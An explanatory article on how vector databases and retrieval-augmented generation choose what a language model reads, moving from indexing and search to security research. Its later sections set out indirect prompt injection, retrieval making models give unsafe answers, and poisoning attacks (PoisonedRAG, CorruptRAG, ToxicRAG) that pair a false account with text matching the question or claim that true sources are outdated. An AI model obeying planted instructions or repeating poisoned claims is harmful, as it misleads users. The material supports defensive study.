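# Vector databases and embedding retrieval in language model applications: what the model reads and the security risks that follow

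## How a vector database selects the text a language model reads

A vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a given query. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Recommendation systems and image search also use vector databases, but the best-known use today is in chatbots. On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which excludes a company's internal files and anything written after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to supply such information. For each question, the application first searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and pastes the best matches into the model's prompt.

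The model then answers using a few pages that a search step selected from thousands or millions. Many of the possible failures, whether accidental or caused by an attack, occur in that step or in the pages it returns.

### One document, from upload to answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about its staff handbook, and someone in personnel uploads a new leave policy. The application extracts the text and splits it into chunks, often a few hundred words long, which it embeds and retrieves as units. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. A small chunk can isolate a single rule but may lose the sentence that explains whom the rule covers, while a larger chunk includes other material that takes up room in the prompt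 and makes the embedding less specific. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that a sentence such as "This does not apply to contractors" is more likely to be retrieved with the rule it refers to.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers. These models learn from pairs of related texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them. Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The individual numbers generally have no meaning a person could name, and the application uses only the distances between vectors.

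The database stores each vector with the chunk's text and metadata, such as the file name, date, department and perhaps the groups that may open the file. It stores the text because the application will paste that, rather than the vector, into the prompt.

Weeks later an employee asks, "Who pays my train fare if my manager calls me back from holiday?" The application embeds the question, either with the model that embedded the chunks or, as Lewis and colleagues did, with a second model trained to match it. It then retrieves the k chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, a step called top-k retrieval. The developer chooses k; Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 and with 10.

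Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. The embedding model computes a chunk's vector before anyone asks a question, so the same vector has to serve for every question. Because a reranker processes both texts together, it can detect that a passage on leave covers parental leave and doesn't mention being recalled from holiday. The reranker has to run once for every candidate, so developers apply it to a shortlist of perhaps a few dozen chunks from the first search, and it cannot recover a chunk which that search left out.

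Last, the application assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the remaining chunks, any earlier messages, and the employee's question. These make up the context, which is all the text the model gets for this answer. The model then writes its reply, often citing the file each chunk came from.

### Cosine similarity and a toy index

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b,

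cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. If every vector has length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the sum of products remains.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, the employee's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the knowledge base holds three chunks whose vectors all have length 1.

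| Chunk | Vector | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Expenses policy | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

With k = 2, the application pastes the leave policy and the expenses policy into the prompt. The model reads only those two and gets no indication that a canteen menu exists.

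The omission does no harm here, but the cut-off depends only on rank. If someone uploaded a fourth chunk that scored 0.90, the expenses policy would fall to third place, and the model would answer a question about train fares without it, even though nobody had edited or deleted the policy. A plain top-k search can also include irrelevant text, because it returns k chunks even when nothing in the store is relevant to the question. With k = 3, the menu goes into the prompt along with the rest.

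Implementations differ slightly in how they measure similarity. For vectors of length 1, ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine, since the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine. Lewis and colleagues used the sum of products without dividing by the lengths, so a long vector can outscore a short one that is better aligned with the query.

### Searching without looking at every vector

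A database can score a few thousand chunks one by one, but the work grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, timed this exhaustive method at 94 milliseconds per query for a million vectors of 128 numbers each. Text embeddings are often several times longer, and a busy service has many users at once.

The Hierarchical Navigable Small World graph (HNSW) is now among the most widely used indexes in vector databases. It computes distances to only a small part of the collection, so its results are approximate and it is not guaranteed to find the true nearest neighbours.

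The index is a layered graph in which each vector is a node linked to some of the vectors near it. Every vector is in the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many higher layers each new vector also joins. Under the setting that Malkov and Yashunin recommend, each layer has on average 1/M as many vectors as the layer below it, where M is the number of links a new vector makes in each layer. At M = 16, a million vectors would put about 62,500 in the first layer above the bottom, 3,900 in the next, then 244, 15 and one. Because the upper layers have so few vectors, their links span long distances.

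A search runs as follows.

1. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer and compute its distance from the query.
2. Check that node's neighbours in the same layer and move to the closest. Repeat until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current node.
3. Drop to the layer below, keep the same node as the starting point, and repeat the process with that layer's shorter links.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best candidates found so far instead of a single node. Take the closest one whose neighbours are still unchecked, check them, and add any that beat the worst entry on the list, which then drops off if the list is too long. Stop when the closest unchecked candidate lies farther away than everything on the list, and return the k nearest entries.

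The last step keeps a list because a simple descent can get stuck at a node whose neighbours are all farther from the query than the node itself, even when a closer vector exists elsewhere in the graph. A longer list lets the search escape more of these dead ends but requires more distance calculations. Malkov and Yashunin call the list's length ef, and it is the main setting an operator can change after building the index.

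Linking each vector only to its closest neighbours also causes problems in dense clusters. A thousand near-identical meeting notes would link only to each other, and a search that entered the cluster could not leave. HNSW therefore does not link a new vector to a candidate that lies closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the new vector, which leaves room for links in other directions. Malkov and Yashunin found that without this rule, searches on clustered data got stuck at the cluster boundaries and could not reach high accuracy.

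The database adds new vectors to the graph one at a time without rebuilding it, so a chunk can appear in answers almost as soon as someone uploads it. This is convenient, but it also means that indexing has no natural pause for anyone to review the new material.

HNSW is popular, but how well it scales is not fully settled. Malkov and Yashunin derive search times that grow only with the logarithm of the collection's size, but they assume an ideal graph that HNSW merely approximates, and their supporting simulations used vectors of few dimensions. They leave open whether the result holds for high-dimensional data. HNSW still beat the rival open-source methods by a wide margin in their speed tests on vectors of about 100 to 270 numbers.

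HNSW's main drawback is its memory use, since its links take roughly 60 to 450 bytes per vector on top of the vectors themselves. Another technique, the inverted-list index, saves time by sorting the vectors into groups around central points and searching only the few groups whose centres are nearest the query. A third, product quantization, saves space by splitting each vector into short segments and replacing each segment with the number of the closest entry in a small codebook. This can shrink a vector of 128 four-byte numbers from 512 bytes to 64. Systems often combine inverted lists with product quantization. On 200 million image vectors, Malkov and Yashunin measured 64 gigabytes of memory for HNSW, against 30 and 23.5 for two compressed indexes built with Faiss, Facebook's open-source library for similarity search.

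### What approximation loses and what keywords add

The standard measure of the loss is recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the search found. If a search of the toy index returned the expenses policy and the canteen menu, its recall would be one half, and the model would answer a question about holidays with no leave policy in its context. The database would show no error, because it returned two results as requested. At a recall of 0.95 and k = 10, the search misses an average of one true neighbour every two queries. An inverted list can miss a chunk that lies just inside a group the search skipped, and compression can swap the ranking of two chunks with almost equal scores.

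Recall compares an approximate search with an exact one. It does not measure whether the nearest chunks hold the answer, and even an exact search can return chunks that don't. Lewis and colleagues examined this with FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, for which human annotators had marked the articles that contain the evidence. The top retrieved passage came from a marked article for 71% of the claims, and at least one of the top ten did for 90%. For the remaining 10%, the model had to judge the claim without a passage from any marked article. Their index was itself approximate, so these figures combine errors from the approximate search with cases where the nearest passages came from other articles.

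Embeddings are weakest on exact strings. A part number, an error code or an unusual surname may be the whole point of a question but barely change its vector. Keyword search handles such strings well. Its classic scoring formula, BM25, ranks a chunk higher the more often it contains the query's words and the rarer those words are in the collection. But keyword search misses synonyms, so a search for "holiday" finds nothing in a document that only uses "annual leave". When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with BM25, accuracy on FEVER rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, which they attributed to claims full of names. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same change reduced the share of correct answers from 44.0% to 31.8%.

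Hybrid search runs both vector search and BM25 keyword search, then merges the results. Cosine and BM25 scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each chunk's position in the two lists. It gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank) for each list the chunk appears in, where 60 is the customary constant, and orders the chunks by their totals. *Why Vector Search Alone Isn't Enough* (Chauhan) describes an internal company search tool that merges BM25 and vector results this way.

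Merging can make the results worse as well as better. Suppose the employee's question contains a rare word from the canteen menu, so that a keyword search ranks the menu first, the leave policy second and the expenses policy third. The leave policy then totals 1/61 + 1/62, about 0.0325. The menu gets 1/63 + 1/61, about 0.0323, and the expenses policy gets 1/62 + 1/63, about 0.0320. With k = 2, the menu now replaces the expenses policy. If the rare word had been the code of an expenses form instead, merging would have helped the employee.

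### Origins, and how common embedding search is now

RAG dates from 2020. Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, joined a retriever to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards. They indexed a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia using Faiss with HNSW. Their system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, while T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 34.5%. To combine a question with a retrieved passage, they "simply concatenate them". They did this separately for each passage and averaged the model's predictions, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Most applications now put all the chunks into a single prompt, so the model itself determines how much each one affects the answer.

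One experiment by Lewis and colleagues bears directly on security. They built a second index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and asked the same model who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between then and the 2018 index. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong year's index. Exchanging the documents was enough to change most of the answers without changing the model's parameters. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because an operator can update such a system without retraining it. They called the memory "human-writable" but did not discuss who could write to it. The documents did not determine every answer, however. On Natural Questions, the system still answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so some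 of its knowledge came from training.

The technique spread with chatbots. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), an opinion piece on a software developer's blog, says that the models of 2022 and 2023 accepted prompts of only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so the only way to work with a long text was to cut it up and embed the pieces. The piece argues that today's far longer contexts have made the vector database optional. That is plausible for a staff handbook, which may fit entirely in the prompt. The argument is weaker for large collections, such as the 21 million chunks of the 2020 experiment, which total about two billion words.

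Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools, offer another alternative. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) contrasts the fixed pipeline of embedding search with retrieval in which the model decides how to search and adapts to the difficulty of the query. Coding assistants already work this way. hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* points out that Claude Code still retrieves, but through its own searches instead of relying on a vector database alone.

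In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) describe embedding search as the default in most RAG systems, with keyword methods also widely used. They compared the two by having agents running on five different models answer 116 questions about long chat histories. The agents searched either by embedding or with grep, a decades-old command that finds every line containing a given string or pattern. When the search results went directly into the conversation, agents scored higher with grep in all ten pairings of model and agent software, by between 1.7 and 23.3 percentage points. When the search tool wrote its results to a file that the agent then had to open, agents scored higher with embedding search in five of the ten. In a further experiment that varied the amount of irrelevant material, neither method consistently scored higher.

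The study by Sen and colleagues is good evidence that agents can often do without a vector database, but weak evidence about which search method finds more. Its questions often depended on exact dates and facts, which suits grep, and the researchers expressly do not claim that grep is better in general. By their description, their own agent software gave the model the top 15 embedding matches before it began to search, so the grep runs also used embeddings. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in the other under what look like the same conditions, a gap larger than most of the differences between the two search methods.

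Many companies that use embedding search no longer run the index themselves. In a VentureBeat survey of 101 organisations with more than 100 employees, 40% used OpenAI's file search and 38% used Google's Vertex AI Search, both ahead of every dedicated vector database. The sample is small, but the pattern is credible because these hosted services handle the chunking and embedding. Their customers may never look at which chunks the search returned.

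### What a similarity score leaves out

A similarity score indicates how closely two texts resemble each other in subject and wording. It does not measure truth, authority or permission.

Embedding similarity doesn't measure whether a text is true, who approved it or who may read it. A leave policy that grants 25 days and a superseded one that grants 20 share nearly every sentence, so their embeddings are almost the same and either may rank first. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) lists this among the problems that begin when a demonstration is applied to real company data: documents disagree, some are out of date, and employees have different permissions. An intern's draft and the version the board signed can also have almost the same vector. Someone who writes a false passage in the words employees are likely to use in their questions can expect it to rank high. This is the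 basis of poisoning, the planting of content to steer later answers as the attacker wants. The closest match to a question about long-term sick leave may be a confidential letter about one colleague's illness, and it scores the same whoever is asking. A database can filter on dates, authors and access lists stored as metadata, but someone has to record them correctly, and the application has to apply the filter to every query.

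The later cases also depend on the fact that the system prompt, the retrieved chunks and the employee's question reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The headings or markers that separate them are tokens in that sequence too. A program that looks up a customer's name in an ordinary database can send the command and the name separately, so that a name that reads like a command never runs as one. Standard language models have no such separate channel. Their developers train them to give priority to the system prompt and to treat documents as material to work on. The models usually do so, but this is a learned tendency, and a model may still carry out an instruction that appears in a chunk. This is called indirect prompt injection.

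Both problems also occur without embeddings. An agent that searches files with grep also reads text that other people wrote, and a long context filled with whole documents is still one stream of tokens. Embedding search adds a selection rule that an outsider can exploit without seeing the database, because text that matches a query's subject and wording tends to rank well.

### Who can write, who can read, and what can go wrong

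Only the personnel department writes to the store that holds the staff handbook, but few knowledge bases are that restricted. A support assistant may index customers' tickets, an office assistant may index its user's incoming email, and a research tool may index public web pages. In each case, strangers can add text that the model will later read. Some agents also save notes on past conversations and retrieve them later, so an ordinary user adds text to the store just by talking to the agent.

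Anyone who can question the assistant can read the store indirectly, through the answers. The database's operators, and anyone who breaks into it, can read the chunks and their embeddings directly. When several organisations, called tenants, share one system, each depends on the others' queries never reaching its chunks.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 research works by where an attacker acts and what the attacker wants. Of the 64 that chiefly present attacks, 42 describe putting bad content into the store before any search, and 16 describe extracting private content from it. Five describe tampering with the search itself, and one describes an attack that starts from instructions in the retrieved text, although several of the 42 also involve planting instructions. By contrast, only 4 of the 56 works on defences cover protecting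 the knowledge base at the point where content comes in. These counts of papers reflect what researchers find interesting and easy to test, and don't show how often anyone attacks a working system or by which route.

Xu and colleagues classify the attacker's aims using the traditional division of computer security into integrity, availability and confidentiality. Each corresponds to a kind of harm in a RAG system.

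Wrong answers are a failure of integrity, as when the employee asks about holiday and the model repeats a figure from a forged policy. Refused answers are a failure of availability. A planted passage leads the model to decline a legitimate question, or to reply that it has no information, even though the right document is in the store. Leaked data is a failure of confidentiality. This includes both the leak of the colleague's medical letter and the slow copying of a whole knowledge base through thousands of innocent-looking questions.

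An attacker who wants the model to answer wrongly or refuse to answer usually needs some way to write to the store. Extracting confidential text can require only permission to ask questions. An outsider who can only write to the store may also cause a leak by planting an instruction that makes the model send out what an authorised user can read.

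## How harmless documents change a model's behaviour: the Bloomberg safety comparison

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe even when nobody has tampered with the documents. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and similar harms, and mostly test those refusals with a question on its own. In a RAG system, the same question arrives with pages of retrieved text. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg and the University of Maryland, compared the two situations.

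Bloomberg researchers asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. They selected the passages with BM25, a keyword search method, so the results do not depend on embeddings or a vector database. They used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to classify the answers.

The models were generally less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) on its own and to 9.2% (about 514) with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. An and colleagues also tried existing red-teaming methods, which search for prompts that get past a model's safety training, and found them less effective with retrieval. A developer who relies on those methods could miss weaknesses that appear only when documents are in the prompt.

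### Model, documents or reading skill

An and colleagues examined three possible causes: the model's own safety, the safety of the documents, and the model's skill at using documents. The model's own safety matters, since the models that were safest without retrieval tended to be the safest with it. But Llama-3-8B, which had an almost perfect safety score without retrieval, still became less safe with it.

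Differences in how well models find facts in retrieved text make it harder to rank them by safety. A model that does this badly may give few harmful answers simply because it can't find the facts it would need, and a test would then wrongly count it as safe.

Of the retrieved documents, 94.7% were safe. Unsafe documents could still explain some of the unsafe answers, because a system usually retrieves several documents at once. With five per question and the unsafe ones scattered at random, about 24% of questions would come with at least one unsafe document. The stronger evidence is that a safe model could produce unsafe answers even when given safe documents. An and colleagues suggest that a harmless passage on a dangerous subject can prompt the model to recall harmful details from its training that it would otherwise have withheld.

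### Follow-up tests with controlled documents

Whether a document is safe depends on the question it is used to answer. An encyclopedia article on a type of bomb is ordinary reference material, but it may contain the answer to a harmful question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this with 346 of the harmful questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated from a prompt for questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The documents were supplied directly instead of being retrieved by a search. Each of five small open models received every question under four conditions: with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents.

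The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly, so lower is safer.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

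Unsafe answers rose by far the most when the documents contained the answer. The models were safer with unrelated documents than with none, so the longer prompt alone did not cause the rise. Part of that safety was accidental, because the models often refused on the ground that the documents did not cover the question, without mentioning that it was dangerous.

Documents that were on topic but didn't contain the answer had mixed effects on safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers judge the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less safe. Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the information and then listed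 steps anyway. An and colleagues suspected this kind of recall, but it was pronounced in only one of the five models.

The models that did best on harmless questions with documents tended to answer fewer of the harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). If safety came mostly from poor reading skill, we would expect the better readers to answer more of them. Five models are too few to be conclusive.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a broader effect when they gave eight open models harmful requests along with real web pages, sorted by whether each page opposed or enabled the act. GPT-4o scored each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score was 1.80 with no page and 2.91 with the most enabling pages. Pages that argued or warned against the act still raised it to 2.25. The increase appeared in seven of the eight models and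 was statistically reliable in five.

In one case, a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page, although the page contained no threat to copy. When Nawal and colleagues masked the words specific to the dangerous subject but kept the page's warning tone, the model refused again. With unrelated pages, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The two studies' results may differ because they used different requests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used factual questions, to which a model can truthfully reply that the documents lack the fact. Nawal and colleagues also requested pieces of writing, which a model can produce without any fact from the page.

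Nawal and colleagues' work also casts doubt on the count of safe documents in the Bloomberg study. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of their pages that directly enabled the harmful act. If the check on the Wikipedia passages missed a similar share, some of the "safe" ones may have contained the answers. The measured rates of unsafe answers also depend on which classifier judges the answers. The three that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared agreed only moderately, although their overall trends were similar.

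The effect also appears in later models than those in the original study, but there is little evidence about the strongest systems. Nawal and colleagues repeated the test with opposing pages on six models they class as closed, and the score rose on all of them. It rose by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused nearly everything. None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, an obstacle other outside researchers also face.

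### The gain in accuracy

Developers accept such side effects because retrieval makes answers more accurate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered between 3.6% and 9.6% correctly without documents, and between 82.4% and 91.9% correctly with documents that included the answer. The higher scores are close to an upper limit, because no real search engine finds the right page every time. When the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the useful evidence, accuracy fell to between 20.4% and 33.3%, still several times the score without retrieval.

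A model can gain this much only by relying more on what it reads than on what it learned in training. The same reliance makes its answers worse when the document is wrong.

### When a document contradicts the model

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each paired with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts and compared each model's reply with the one it gave without a document.

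GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 90% of the time when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, and 61% of the time when the document was wrong and its own answer was right. Claude Opus used correct documents just as often but followed wrong ones only 31% of the time, so a model can be more sceptical without losing the benefit of retrieval.

Models accepted small errors more readily than large ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug, which the original document gave as 30 milligrams. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20. It accepted 45 when the document was altered to that figure, but answered 20 when the document gave 300. The superseded leave policy from the staff handbook, which gives 20 days instead of 25, is the kind of small error a model is unlikely to reject.

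Models in 2026 still defer to documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These figures overstate the problem, because many of the facts were obscure and GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without help. A model that can't name the director of an obscure film has little reason to reject a sentence that names one. Yet in a variant that restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, it repeated the false answer just as often on the questions it had got right.

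The instructions had the largest effect in the experiment. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%. The open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 51% and 71% of the time. Few RAG applications can use this remedy as it stands, because a model has no knowledge of its own about a company's leave policy, for example, and telling it to disregard the documents would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

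The instruction is also weaker against realistic text than against a single sentence. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established a model's own answer to each question, then told it to rely on its own knowledge while showing it a passage. GPT-5.2 kept its answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The questions had more than one defensible answer, so a changed answer was not always a mistake. Still, a credible passage can often override an explicit instruction, which also helps anyone who plants false passages.

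How often a model relies on its documents rather than its memory depends on the prompt, so no single percentage describes it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts that stated a false fact, such as the wrong capital of a country, and then asked about it. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the question, from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course", changed the share of answers drawn from memory by 95 percentage points. To find out how an assistant treats conflicting documents, an operator has to test it with that assistant's own prompts.

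### When the documents lack the answer

More often the retrieved text is correct but incomplete. If the employee who was called back from holiday asks about the train fare and the search returns only a page on how to file expenses, the model should reply that the documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, examined how often models reply this way.

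A context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a false passage can be sufficient. A program can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so with 93% accuracy on 115 examples that people had labelled.

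Joren and colleagues used this method to sort questions from three public collections, then graded each response as correct, wrong or declined. In one collection, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

Retrieval raised the number of correct answers but made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Of the questions the models stopped declining, they answered some correctly and others wrongly. With retrieval, they gave wrong answers more often than they declined, even when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not remove the problem. Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of any text makes a model more confident.

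Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers. The leading models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly because they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes because the text supplied a missing piece of information or they guessed correctly. Training models on examples that end in "I don't know" did not work reliably either, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

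A separate filter did better. It uses the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and withholds the answer if the risk exceeds a threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the filter raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, although in some tests it was no better than the model's confidence alone. The operator sets the threshold, so a medical service can decline more questions to give fewer wrong answers.

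## Planting false passages in a knowledge base: PoisonedRAG and its successors

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers gave the false text directly to the model. An attacker usually can't do that, and instead has to get the text into the knowledge base and make the search pick it out of thousands or millions of chunks. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few planted passages per question can be enough, and the later attacks described here build on its method.

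### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker chooses some questions in advance and a false answer for each. In Zou and colleagues' example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. The attack succeeds if the assistant gives the false answer to anyone who asks the question.

The attacker can only add a few passages for each chosen question, and can't read the knowledge base or query the language model. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker could edit Wikipedia pages that an operator later copies, publish web pages that a crawler collects, or, for a company's private files, act as an insider.

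PoisonedRAG tests two versions of the attack: a black-box version, in which the attacker has no access to the embedding model, and a white-box version, in which the attacker has a copy. The white-box version is realistic because many operators use public models. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, uses a freely downloadable one by default.

### Why the passage has two parts

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that its embedding is close enough to the question's to rank among the top k results. The generation condition is that a model that reads the passage gives the false answer.

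Text that meets one condition can easily fail the other. A copy of the question is the closest possible match, but it contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such copies for Natural Questions, they took all five places in the search results, yet the false answer appeared for only 3% of the questions. Short false statements without the question produced the false answer for 69% of the questions, but filled only about half of the places.

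The attack therefore joins two pieces of text. The first is a false account of about 30 words, written by a language model. The attacker can test it privately by showing it to a model along with the question, and GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts on average to write one that worked. The second piece keeps the passage's embedding close to the question's. In the black-box version, this piece is the question itself, which matches well under almost any embedding model and does not weaken the false account. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the embedding model to adjust this piece's wording and raise the whole passage's similarity score.

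Knowing the embedding model made little difference to the attack's success. With Google's PaLM 2, both versions succeeded on 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, so keeping the embedding model secret is weak protection.

### A planted chunk in the toy index

In the toy index, the employee's question about the train fare has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Suppose someone plants a chunk with the claim that employees always pay their own fare, and its vector is also (0.8, 0.6). The chunk's score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00.

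| Chunk | Score | In the prompt when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted chunk | 1.00 | Yes |
| Leave policy | 0.96 | Yes |
| Expenses policy | 0.80 | No |
| Canteen menu | 0.60 | No |

The expenses policy drops out of the prompt. If the leave policy doesn't mention fares, the planted claim is the only information about fares the model is given. A second planted chunk with the same vector would push out the leave policy too.

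A real planted passage would not match the question perfectly, because the false statement shifts its vector. But it only has to outscore the lowest-ranked genuine chunk that would otherwise be retrieved. A larger knowledge base protects against this only if it contains more chunks that are close to the question. Adding a million canteen menus would change nothing in the table, since they would all rank below the expenses policy.

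### The original results

Zou and colleagues used three public collections of questions, each with its own knowledge base. One, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and another, MS-MARCO, has Bing search queries, with web pages as its documents. For each collection, they attacked 100 questions, planting five passages and retrieving five chunks per question. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the reply contained the false answer.

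| Collection | Chunks in the knowledge base | Success, black-box | Success, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

The ranges cover PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Five passages are about two of every million passages in the smallest knowledge base. The attack worked as well on the 21 million Wikipedia chunks that Lewis and colleagues had used, where the black-box version succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

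The black-box passages also changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, and they appeared in the search results for 0.3% of those questions. An operator who monitors only the assistant's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest because all eight models are obsolete. The experimental design also favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and retrieved five chunks, so planted text made up 96% of the search results for Natural Questions, and the models rarely had a genuine chunk to compare it with. When they retrieved 50 chunks, at most five of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

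### One planted passage per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question, so genuine chunks usually remain in the prompt. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the planted passage states the false answer and adds that many sources giving the true one are out of date, which gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine chunks. The claim is also plausible in a system meant to supply newer information than the model learned in training.

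*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a short story. The planted passage states that the true answer used to be accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites a list of supposed authorities that now agree on the false one. The attack used one passage per question and was tested on 100 questions from each of the same three collections, with four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 22% to 46% across the three when it was also limited to one passage per question, so much of its original success evidently came from filling the prompt with several planted passages.

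ToxicRAG's retrieval rates should be read with caution because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, they count a hit on any planted passage, including one written for a different question. The tests also did not search the full collections. The index for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. Five passages drawn from it at random would include a planted one about 95% of the time, so the reported retrieval rate of 100% is barely better than chance. On MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 genuine passages, the search returned a planted passage for only 66% of the questions.

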